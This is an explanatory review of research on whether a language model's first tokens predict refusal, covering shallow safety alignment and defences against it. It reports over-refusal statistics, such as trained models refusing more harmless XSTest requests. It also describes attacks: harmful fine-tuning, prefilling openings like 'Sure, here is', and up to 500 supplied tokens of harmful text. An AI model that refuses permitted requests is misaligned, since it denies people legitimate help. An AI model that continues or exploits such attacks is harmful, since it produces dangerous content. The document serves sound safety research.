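# Do first-token signals predict what a language model does over a whole response?

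## What a first-token signal is and what it means for one to predict

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A response is a refusal if, taken as a whole, it declines the request, and compliant if it carries the request out. Refusals tend to start with phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and many compliant responses start with phrases like "Sure" or "Here is". Many researchers have therefore studied how much of a response they can predict from its first token, or from what the model computes when writing that token.

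First-token signals are appealing partly because they take little computation. They need a single step of generation, while a full response may run to hundreds of tokens, and a reasoning model's to thousands. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, propose cutting off or rerouting greetings, thank-you replies and refusals after that one step, simply to save computation. For safety, the timing matters more than the savings. At the first token the model has not yet written anything harmful, so a warning can still stop the response, whereas a filter that works on finished text can act only after the harmful part has been written.

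### How a response comes about

From a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. The program appends that token to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the next position, this time from the prompt plus the token just written. The loop runs until the sampler draws a special end token. The probability of a whole response y is then a product, which Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, take as their starting point:

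p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × … × p(end | x, y)

Every factor after the first is conditioned on the first token, y₁. An early token can affect later ones only through this conditioning. Ordinary generation also never deletes a token, so if the sampler draws "Sure", the model has to continue a text that begins with "Sure", even if the continuation retracts it.

How much the first token shapes a response depends on the outcome being measured. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct open its answers to school mathematics problems with its twentieth-ranked token instead of its first. The average probability of the opening token fell from 0.653 to about 0.000013. The rest of the text changed too, with continuations that were more varied in meaning even after Kim and No removed the opener, but accuracy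 fell only from 87.69% to 85.41%.

A token well after the first can change which final answer is most likely. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, sampled new continuations from every position in GPT-3.5's responses to see where the likely final answer changed. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote the name "Mia". From there, nearly all continuations ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

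Safety training changes these conditional probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make each token of example responses, including refusals, more probable given the tokens before it. Preference-based training uses judgements about which of several responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses those judgements to train a reward model, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the probabilities from the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the usual mixture of these methods changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment.

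Qi and colleagues locate such a change with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q. It is the sum of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)) over all candidate tokens v. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when P gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. Suppose a safety-trained model (P) gives "I" a probability of 0.95 after some harmful request, and the same model before safety training (Q) gave it 0.20. If all other tokens are grouped together, the divergence is about 1.34 (with natural logarithms). If the earlier model had given "I" 0.90, it would be about 0.02. Qi and colleagues compute the divergence at each position of the response, with both models given the same preceding text.

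### What there is to read at the first position

The simplest signal is the sampled first token, which anyone who can see the output has. It is crude because it is a single draw from a distribution that may have been close to even.

The first-token distribution gives the probability of each candidate for the first token. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average first-position probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26, because a harmless answer can start in many ways. Getting these probabilities requires some access to the model, and commercial services may return only part of them. Kainan and Zychlinski, for example, had the top 20 candidates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

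The hidden state is the vector of internal activations that a model computes at each position and layer. In an eight-billion-parameter model of the Llama family, it has 4,096 entries. The model's output layer converts the last hidden state into the candidate probabilities, so the hidden state holds at least as much information as they do. Researchers usually extract this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. For example, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compress the hidden state at the first token of a model's reasoning to 100 dimensions, fit a logistic regression that outputs a probability of eventual refusal, and score it on held-out examples. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

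Sometimes a probe is just an indirect way of reading the next token. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe separates refusals from wrong answers in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Passing the probe's direction through the model's output layer shows which tokens it favours, and the top ten are all variants of "as". The model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe had detected the opening the model was about to write. In other cases, a probe picks up information that the first token doesn't contain. For Qwen3-8B, Ri and colleagues' probe scores 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while a classifier that sees only the text of the first reasoning token scores 0.50.

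### What "predict" can mean

That scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Balanced accuracy, unlike the AUROC, needs a cut-off between "will refuse" and "will comply". It averages the shares of refusals and compliances that the predictor gets right, so a predictor can't score well by always guessing the more common outcome. If a model refuses 83% of the time, always guessing "refusal" gives 83% plain accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

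Both numbers support the claim that the signal and the outcome are correlated over some collection of responses. The meaning of that claim depends on the collection and the labels. Kainan and Zychlinski used first-token probabilities alone to sort about 3,000 chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation, with an accuracy above 99% for three small models. However, their labels come from the type of prompt, so a chat that ends in a harmful request counts as a refusal whether or not the model refused. The signal may still follow the response, since some chats labeled "ordinary conversation" landed near the refusals. Most of these were requests such as translating "the sentence below" with no sentence below, and the models presumably had to explain that they could not help.

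Showing that a first-token signal influences the response, rather than only predicting it, requires an intervention. The experimenter supplies an opening and lets the model continue from it (prefilling), or edits the hidden state, and checks whether the outcome changes. Correlation without demonstrated influence is easy to find. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the hidden state at the first step of a worked solution predicts whether the solution will go wrong (AUROC 0.787, on a small sample of 89), but its subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

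Forcing a model to start with a particular token can change the outcome even when the token it usually starts with barely helps predict that outcome. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two reasoning models. The vast majority opened with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in refusal, so seeing "Okay" barely helps predict whether the model will refuse. But when Yang and colleagues forced one of the models, a Llama 8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, to begin with the single token "Safety", the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful response dropped from 37% to about 4%.

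Another claim is that a signal distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. Whether it can depends on the kind of signal. The candidate probabilities at the first position, and the hidden state from which the model computes them, depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every response to it, apart from small numerical noise. Even if they perfectly predict how likely the prompt is to draw a refusal, they cannot distinguish the responses that refuse from those that comply. The sampled first token can differ between responses. A hidden state computed after the model processes that token can also differ, but only because the token does.

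Reading more of the response gives a predictor more information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the text through the same layers several times, and examines their hidden states over the prompt and the first 16 to 128 tokens of the response. These states carry some signal about correctness, even between two answers to the same question. A high AUROC over a mixed set of prompts doesn't show that a predictor can separate answers to the same question, because task difficulty alone can produce one. For coding and other agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.945 for a predictor that uses only the difficulty of the task and nothing from the run.

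### How much of the outcome the first token settles

For a single prompt, we can quantify this with the prefix value V(h), the probability of the outcome if the model continues from prefix h. The prefix h₀ is the prompt with nothing generated yet, and h₁ adds the first token. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(h) for coding agents, where the outcome is solving the task within the remaining steps. V(h₀) is then the agent's overall success rate on the task, and V is 1 or 0 at the end of a run, when the outcome is known. Re and colleagues define a more general version, the expected value of any numerical score of the finished text given the prefix. If refusals score 1 and everything else scores 0, this value is the probability of refusal. We can estimate V(h) by sampling many continuations from the same prefix and counting how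 often the outcome occurs. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses 16 continuations per prefix, which gives a standard error of about 0.125 when V(h) is 0.5.

The value of a prefix equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by each token's probability. If one possible token raises the chance of refusal, another must lower it. A token that the model was certain to write doesn't change the value.

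A yes-or-no outcome with probability V has variance V(1 − V), which peaks at even odds and vanishes when the outcome is certain. Before the first token the variance is V(h₀)(1 − V(h₀)). After it, what remains on average is E[V(h₁)(1 − V(h₁))], where E averages over the first tokens the model might write. The share of the variance that the first token resolves is therefore

1 − E[V(h₁)(1 − V(h₁))] / [V(h₀)(1 − V(h₀))]

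Suppose that on some prompt a model opens with "I" 60% of the time and with "Here" the other 40%. It refuses in 95% of the responses that open with "I" and in 10% of those that open with "Here". Overall it refuses in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61% of cases, so before the first token is known, the variance of refusal is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. After "I" the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and after "Here" it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The average of these, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.0645. The first token therefore explains 1 − 0.0645/0.238, or about 73%, of the variance. For the same behaviour, the first token predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.93, which sounds closer to certainty than 73% does.

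Now suppose the model always opens with "Okay" and still refuses in 61% of cases. Then V(h₁) equals V(h₀), and the first token resolves nothing. Even if a probe could predict the 61% chance of refusal exactly from the hidden state, the share resolved by the first token would still be zero, because whatever separates the refusals from the other responses happens later. Ri and colleagues use much the same quantity to measure what a longer prefix leaves open. Their "continuation variance" is 4q(1 − q), where q is the refusal rate from a given prefix and the factor of 4 makes the scale run from 0 to 1.

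If first tokens separate a model's responses to a prompt, they also influence those responses. Prefilling a token that the model might have sampled puts the model in the same position as sampling it. So if "I" and "Here" lead to different refusal rates on the same prompt, the token causes the difference, and prefilling would reproduce it. But a token can have a large influence when prefilled without helping to separate the model's own responses. The formula weights each token by its probability, so a token that the model almost never writes adds almost nothing to the average, however large its effect. This is how prefilling "Safety" can transform the behaviour of a model whose own first tokens carry hardly any information.

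If a model always refuses a prompt or always complies with it, the starting variance is zero and there is no share to compute. Many prompts are close to that. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. The model's decision was the same all 20 times for 68% of the prompts and changed at least once for the rest. Twenty samples can miss rare changes, so a prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time would still be refused all 20 times in about four out of five such tests.

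## The refusal openings of Llama 2 and Gemma

The claim that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens goes back to a paper by Qi and colleagues, released in June 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They acknowledge that attackers had already obtained harmful answers by making the response start with "Sure, here is", and that other researchers had noticed that training changes some token positions more than others. Qi and colleagues grouped these observations under the name "shallow safety alignment" and added experiments on two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

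### Stock phrases and what they do

The experiments use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable". The refusals were clearly formulaic, but that alone doesn't show that the opening words cause the rest of the refusal, since a model that was going to refuse anyway could also start this way.

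Qi and colleagues also tested the base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. They started each response with a refusal phrase and let the base model write the rest. GPT-4 then rated each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Supplied opening | Harmful responses, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
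| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Because the experimenters chose the opening, we can conclude that it caused the drop. The more explicit phrases work better, presumably because they leave fewer ways to continue. Someone who writes "I apologize" may still answer, but an answer rarely follows "I apologize, but I cannot". The base models must have learned this from ordinary text. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such phrases likely.

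The scoring slightly overstates how well the phrases work, because it counts a response as harmless if it is rated 4 or drifts off the subject without refusing. More importantly, the experiment shows that safety training could use a shortcut, but not that it does.

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base model along harmful answers to the 330 instructions, which they generated with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training they had undone. The input at the first position is only the request, and each later position adds another token of the harmful answer, so the input at the twentieth includes nineteen of them. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as its base model would. This fits with the finding, discussed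 in the next section, that supplying a harmful opening often gets a harmful response.

In the published version, Qi and colleagues add that KL divergence is a neutral measure of difference, so a large value does not mean that the model has become safer.

Qi and colleagues write that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with per-token KL falling from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. If the late value held for 100 tokens, they would contribute 50 in total, while five early tokens at 1.8 would contribute 9. So for this model, early tokens change the most individually but may well account for a small part of the total change.

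Much of the late change may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues looked for "base-favored tokens", those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. The most frequent ones were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful vocabulary. (One of their comparisons pairs the base model of Llama 3.1 with the chat model of Llama 3, so some of the differences could also come from the change of version.)

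### An extreme case

A short calculation in the paper shows how a model can be both very unlikely to produce a harmful response and entirely ready to continue one. Write a harmful response as its first token, h₁, followed by the rest. Its probability given the request x is

p(response | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest | x, h₁)

If training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, their product is 0, so the model never produces this response in normal use. But if anything puts h₁ in place, the model is certain to produce the rest.

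The same is true with less extreme numbers. Suppose a base model opens with "Step" in 20% of its responses and goes on to give harmful instructions in 90% of those, so that 18% of all its responses open with "Step" and are harmful. If training cuts the probability of "Step" to 0.01% but doesn't change how often harmful instructions follow it, the 18% falls to 0.009%. A test that only samples responses to harmful requests could not distinguish this model from one that had also learned not to give harmful instructions after "Step".

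Suppressing a single token would not be enough in practice, since a harmful answer can start in many ways. But the probabilities at one position must add up to 1, so a model that gives 99% to "I" on harmful requests has only 1% left for all other openings combined. This may be why the stock phrases work so well.

### Undoing safety training, and protecting five tokens

If safety depends on how a response opens, changing the opening should be enough to remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and was 88.9% at the end of the full run. Over those updates, the model's predictions changed most at the first few positions.

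For the converse test, the team fine-tuned on the same data while limiting how much the opening could change. They multiplied the usual push towards each training token by a weight, 2 / (1 + r^β), where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. When r is 1, the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As r rises above 1, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β is larger. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 from the sixth token on. When a token is ten times as likely as it was in the original model, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that.

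With this constraint, the same 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%. For Gemma, the rate was 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9% with the constraint. A run that used the weak setting of 0.1 for every token ended at 86.2%. This run and the constrained one treat every token after the fifth alike, so the protection must come from the first five. Tokens two to five were constrained more tightly than the first, which suggests that the useful unit is a short phrase rather than the first token.

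A moderate constraint of 0.5 at all positions gave 7.2%, close to 4.6%. A strong constraint of 2 at all positions gave 0.5% but stopped the model from learning. Its accuracy after training on school mathematics problems was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% with the five-token version. The experiments show that constraining the opening is enough to block the attack under normal sampling, but they can't establish that it is the only way because none of the settings constrains only the later tokens. They also leave open what the protected model would do if someone supplied a harmful opening. It was trained on 100 harmful answers with almost no constraint after the fifth token, and may never have reached the point in a response where that training would show.

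The result also depends on the size of the first updates. At the first update r is 1 for every token, so the constraint has no effect yet, and a few unconstrained updates are enough to break the model. Qi and colleagues therefore gradually increased the size of the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, the constrained run on harmful examples ended at 29.1%. In another attack, which trains the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to begin its answers affirmatively, the constraint alone gave 69.6% and the constraint with warm-up gave 8.1%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

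Harmless training data can also weaken safety, perhaps partly because of how its responses open. Training Llama 2 to turn questions into database queries raised the success rate of attacks on it from 1.5% to about 15%, mostly within the first ten updates. Chat models assign high probability to opening a helpful answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the database examples start directly with the query. This mismatch produces large updates at the first positions. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that these updates disturb the refusal openings as a side effect, which is plausible.

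### Why training would concentrate on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the text that models see in training. For supervised fine-tuning, nobody naturally writes an example response that starts giving bomb-making instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for responses it writes itself, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice in stopping after a harmful opening. To fix this, they added artificial examples of responses that start harmfully and then refuse. The next section covers how well this worked.

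This explains why models don't learn to interrupt a harmful answer, but not why training on a complete refusal, which may run to hundreds of tokens, should mainly affect the first few. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training on the later tokens of a refusal changes the model little, because the base model can already predict them from the earlier ones.

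The argument depends on how a model learns from an example. At each position, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training then pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first token of a response to a harmful request. Then 1 − p is 0.95. If the same model gives "request" a probability of 0.98 after reading "I cannot fulfill your", 1 − p is only 0.02.

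Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Their assumption, which they call autoregressive consistency, is that for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the training responses a probability above 1 − ε. Under this assumption, a change in the scores barely changes the probabilities at late positions (the squared size of this sensitivity is below 2ε). A small update therefore leaves the late predictions nearly unchanged, so the next update also has little effect there. With small enough updates over a fixed number of rounds, the late predictions stay close to those of the base model. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

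Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues checked the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and reasonably note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where there are many ways to say the same thing. But the theorem gives no guarantee at that level, because with ε at 0.5 the bound is 1, and the quantity it limits is always below 1. The informal argument still applies, but it predicts a milder contrast, since a token with probability 0.5 gets about half the force of one with probability near 0.

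Bach and colleagues base their explanation on distance from the start. They argue that the training signal for a late token is diluted as it passes through a longer context, while an early token influences every later prediction and so collects signal from all of them. This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on predictability. Qi and colleagues measured the gradients (the size and direction of the updates that each token produces) during harmful fine-tuning and found that they were largest at the first positions. But the model's predictions were also worst at those positions, which would produce large gradients regardless of distance.

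Bach and colleagues showed that the late predictions matter by lowering the scores of base-favored tokens at every step while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was writing. This kept the divergence from the base model high throughout the response. An attack that supplies four harmful tokens then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. This result is good evidence that changing the later predictions would make the model safer, but it does little to explain why training had left them unchanged.

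The preference data may also have a similar bias. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different team, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, truncated the responses in preference datasets at various points and found that the difference between preferred and rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. Training on such data would concentrate on those tokens even if learning worked equally well at all positions.

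### Harm that is already decided

Young (2026) derives the concentration from the training objective in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Young considers a model trained to lower the expected harm of its responses, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The central quantity is the expected harm given the text so far, which is the prefix value from the previous section with harm as the outcome.

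Young proves that the gradient at position t depends on how strongly the choice of token there affects this expected harm. If every possible token at position 50 leaves the expected harm unchanged, changing their probabilities would not reduce it, and the gradient from that position is zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the choice of token never affects the expected harm. Moving away from the base model after the horizon carries a penalty and brings no benefit, so the best policy under this objective leaves those positions unchanged. On this view, shallow alignment is optimal under the objective, and more training or better optimisation would not remove it.

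The theory also covers responses whose early tokens mostly, but not completely, determine harm. Young defines the "harm information" of a position as the average reduction in the variance of harm when the token there becomes known. For the first token, dividing this by the total variance gives the share of the outcome it resolves, as defined in the previous section. The upper limit on the gradient at each position is proportional to the square root of the harm information there. In the previous section's example of a model that opens with "I" or "Here", the first token resolved about 73% of the variance. If 300 later tokens shared the other 27% equally, the limit would be about 28 times as high at the first token as at any later one.

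Young assumes that early tokens determine how harmful a response is. The experiments with base models support this for refusal phrases, because supplying one sharply reduced harmful output. But the averages are over responses that the model itself would write, so a position that carries no information about harm in normal use can still matter a great deal after an opening that someone else supplies.

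Inferring unchanged behaviour from weak gradients is also difficult because transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, use the same weights at every position. An update prompted by the first token can therefore change predictions at the fiftieth. Young treats positions as separately adjustable in the result on where the KL divergence ends up, and Bach and colleagues do the same when they refer to parameters that affect early positions. Only measurement can show how far changes at the opening affect the rest of the response.

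### Diffusion language models

In all these models, the first token in the response is also the first one written. Diffusion language models instead start with a response made up entirely of blanks, predict every position at once, fill in some of the blanks, and repeat until none are left. They can therefore fill in a word in the middle of the response before the opening.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, in *Beyond Token Positions*. When the safety-trained versions faced harmful requests, the refusal words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading candidates within the first 8% of the steps and within the first 8% of the positions.

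To vary only the position of a fixed phrase, the team inserted it at one of five places in a blank 128-token response before the first step. The base models got "I'm sorry, I can't help you.", and the safety-trained models got "Sure, here are the following steps:". Another model judged whether the finished responses were harmful.

| Position of the phrase | LLaDA base, refusal phrase | Dream base, refusal phrase | LLaDA safety-trained, compliance phrase | Dream safety-trained, compliance phrase |
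|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 66.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start (1%) | 7.7% | 10.9% | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| 12.5% | 16.6% | 24.6% | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 48.6% | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 29.7% | 5.1% |

A phrase fixed before the rest of the response affects the outcome even when it sits three quarters of the way through, especially in LLaDA, as one would expect if tokens matter because others have to fit around them. But position also matters a lot. In Dream, a refusal phrase removes most of the harm when placed at the start but barely helps at the 75% mark. One likely reason is that refusals in the training text nearly always come at the start, so a later refusal fits well enough with harmful text before it. A late compliance phrase also leaves less room for the harmful steps it announces, which may explain part of its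 weaker effect.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the step at which they intervened. At the chosen step, they fixed "sorry" or "can't" at any open position where it was the leading candidate. In the base models, this lowered the rate of harmful responses when done in the first few steps, but the benefit faded after about the eighth. However, later steps differ in more than timing, because the model has already settled more of the surrounding text. A refusal word may also be the leading candidate less often, and when none was, the researchers changed nothing.

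In the diffusion models, too, an early signal can be present without predicting the outcome. A refusal-related token was the leading candidate at some point in the first 16 positions in 98% of LLaDA's harmful responses and 100% of its safe ones. The signal lasted about 21 steps in a row in the safe responses but only 7 in the harmful ones, and the model ended up writing a refusal token in 98% of the safe responses and 4.1% of the harmful ones. Dream showed the same pattern. A monitor that looked only for the appearance of a refusal candidate would therefore flag nearly every response, whether safe or harmful.

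### ShallowDefend: deciding later, on purpose

A left-to-right model can also delay its decision. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instruct a model to begin each output with a line on the user's likely intent, then write a line containing either COMPLY or REFUSE, and then reply. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B in this format on a mix of harmless conversations and conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. In the simpler of two versions, the model received a reward at the last turn if its label matched the conversation's known type and a reply followed.

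Training raised the average share of safe responses across five safety benchmarks from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3. The instructions alone, without training, gave 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen3. The trained models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

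Ma and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones under the same instructions. They measured the KL divergence on the same fixed text for all the models, an ordinary reply by the original model that contains no assessment or decision. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally comes, peaked around where the decision normally comes, and then faded. This looks like the Llama 2 pattern moved to a later position, but the evidence is indirect because the peak matches the decision only in approximate token count.

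In a more informative test, the experimenters replaced the model's assessment and decision on 104 held-out attacks with a standard text ending in the label REFUSE or COMPLY. After REFUSE, even the untrained models always replied safely. The Llama 2 base model had mostly done the same after a refusal phrase. After COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than their untrained counterparts. The forced label made almost no difference to one of the trained Llama models. So training had changed the replies as well as the labels, even though the reward in the simpler version of the training depended only on the label.

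This extra protection had limits. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal decision and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, a few tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama's safety lasted longer and declined gradually. The trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than the untrained one.

Training on the assessment alone, without the decision line, did more damage than any other change the team tried. On attacks written by people, the resulting model was less safe than the original Llama. Removing the assessment instead did much less damage.

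The decision also helps predict whether an individual response is harmful. Ma and colleagues sampled twelve outputs per harmful request at various settings. In the untrained Llama, a few samples had COMPLY instead of the model's usual REFUSE. About two thirds of those were harmful, compared with almost none of the samples with REFUSE. The first token could not have distinguished the two groups, because the format makes every output start with "Intent".

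## Whether models recover from a harmful opening

Safety-trained models rarely start a harmful answer on their own, so researchers have to prefill a harmful opening to study what follows. The fraction of continuations that are harmful estimates the prefix value, with harm as the outcome, for an opening the model did not generate. The more often the model goes on to refuse, the less the opening controls the rest of the response.

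### Llama 2 after 5 to 40 supplied tokens

Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained Llama 2's responses with the first tokens of the harmful answers they had used to measure KL divergence. With no supplied text, almost none of its responses were harmful. The share rose to 42.1% after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20, and 57.0% after 40. The first five tokens therefore account for about three quarters of the total rise, and the increase from 20 to 40 tokens is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The base model's rate with no supplied text was 68.6%. The 43% of Llama 2's responses scored as harmless after 40 tokens may not all have been refusals, since the scoring also counts weak or rambling answers as harmless.

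To teach recovery, the team wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request, as in ordinary safety training. Otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence. The team also mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

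After this training, only 2.8% of responses were harmful with 5 supplied tokens, and 4.5% with 40. The model's win rate against a reference model on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Llama 2 seems to have learned easily from examples to stop after a harmful start. However, the test supplied at most 40 tokens and the training had covered up to 100, so we don't know whether the model would also stop much later in a harmful answer.

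### Longer openings and newer models

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied up to the first 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers of that length, so the team fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used its answers. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 supplied tokens, including for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from the same year, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

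These figures may understate recovery, because Zhang and colleagues only searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". They would count a model as failing if it refused at the sixtieth token, or if it switched to harmless text without using one of those phrases.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), a different team from the one behind *First Token Matters*, used a better measure in *J-Anchor*. They let each model write up to 512 new tokens, and a classifier judged whether the new text carried out the harmful request. They tested Llama 3.1 and three newer small models, with reasoning mode switched off in the two Qwen models. The short opening was the same for every request, while the long one was the first 500 tokens of an answer to that request. The table gives the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

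| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supplied opening | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Short opening | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 67.7% |
| 500 tokens | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Short opening, after recovery training | 0.3% | – | 0.3% | – |
| 500 tokens, after recovery training | 60.1% | – | 6.7% | – |
| 500 tokens, start-of-turn marker reinserted | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 14.7% |

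The newer models refuse nearly everything when asked directly, yet they are no better than Llama 3.1 at recovering. Two other request sets gave similar results, and with a second grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate after 500 tokens was 96% to 99% for all four models. Late recoveries therefore can't change the overall results much, at least for models this small. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found the same weakness in all 50 open-weight models they tested, from six providers and including larger models, although some reasoning models were more robust.

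The 500-token condition is more useful as a measurement than as a model of a realistic threat, because anyone who has the first 500 tokens of a detailed harmful answer probably also has a source for the rest. The short opening contains no harmful information, yet it was enough to produce a harmful answer to about two thirds or more of the requests.

### How far recovery training reaches

Recovery training helps less as the supplied text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested recovery-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B and found that refusal rates fell to about 40% with 500 tokens of supplied text. The recovery-trained Gemma 2 refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the request set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. They describe the result as an arms race, in which an attacker only has to supply more text than the training covered.

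This may be too pessimistic, since the limit varies a lot between models. When Yang and colleagues tested the same method after 500 tokens, Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses 56% to 66% of the time, but Qwen3.5 did so only 4% to 18% of the time. If the training examples broke off within the first 100 tokens, as in the original method, what Qwen3.5 learned extends far beyond them. Neither model became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals rose from 7.6% to 10.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 6.0% to 9.2% for Qwen3.5.

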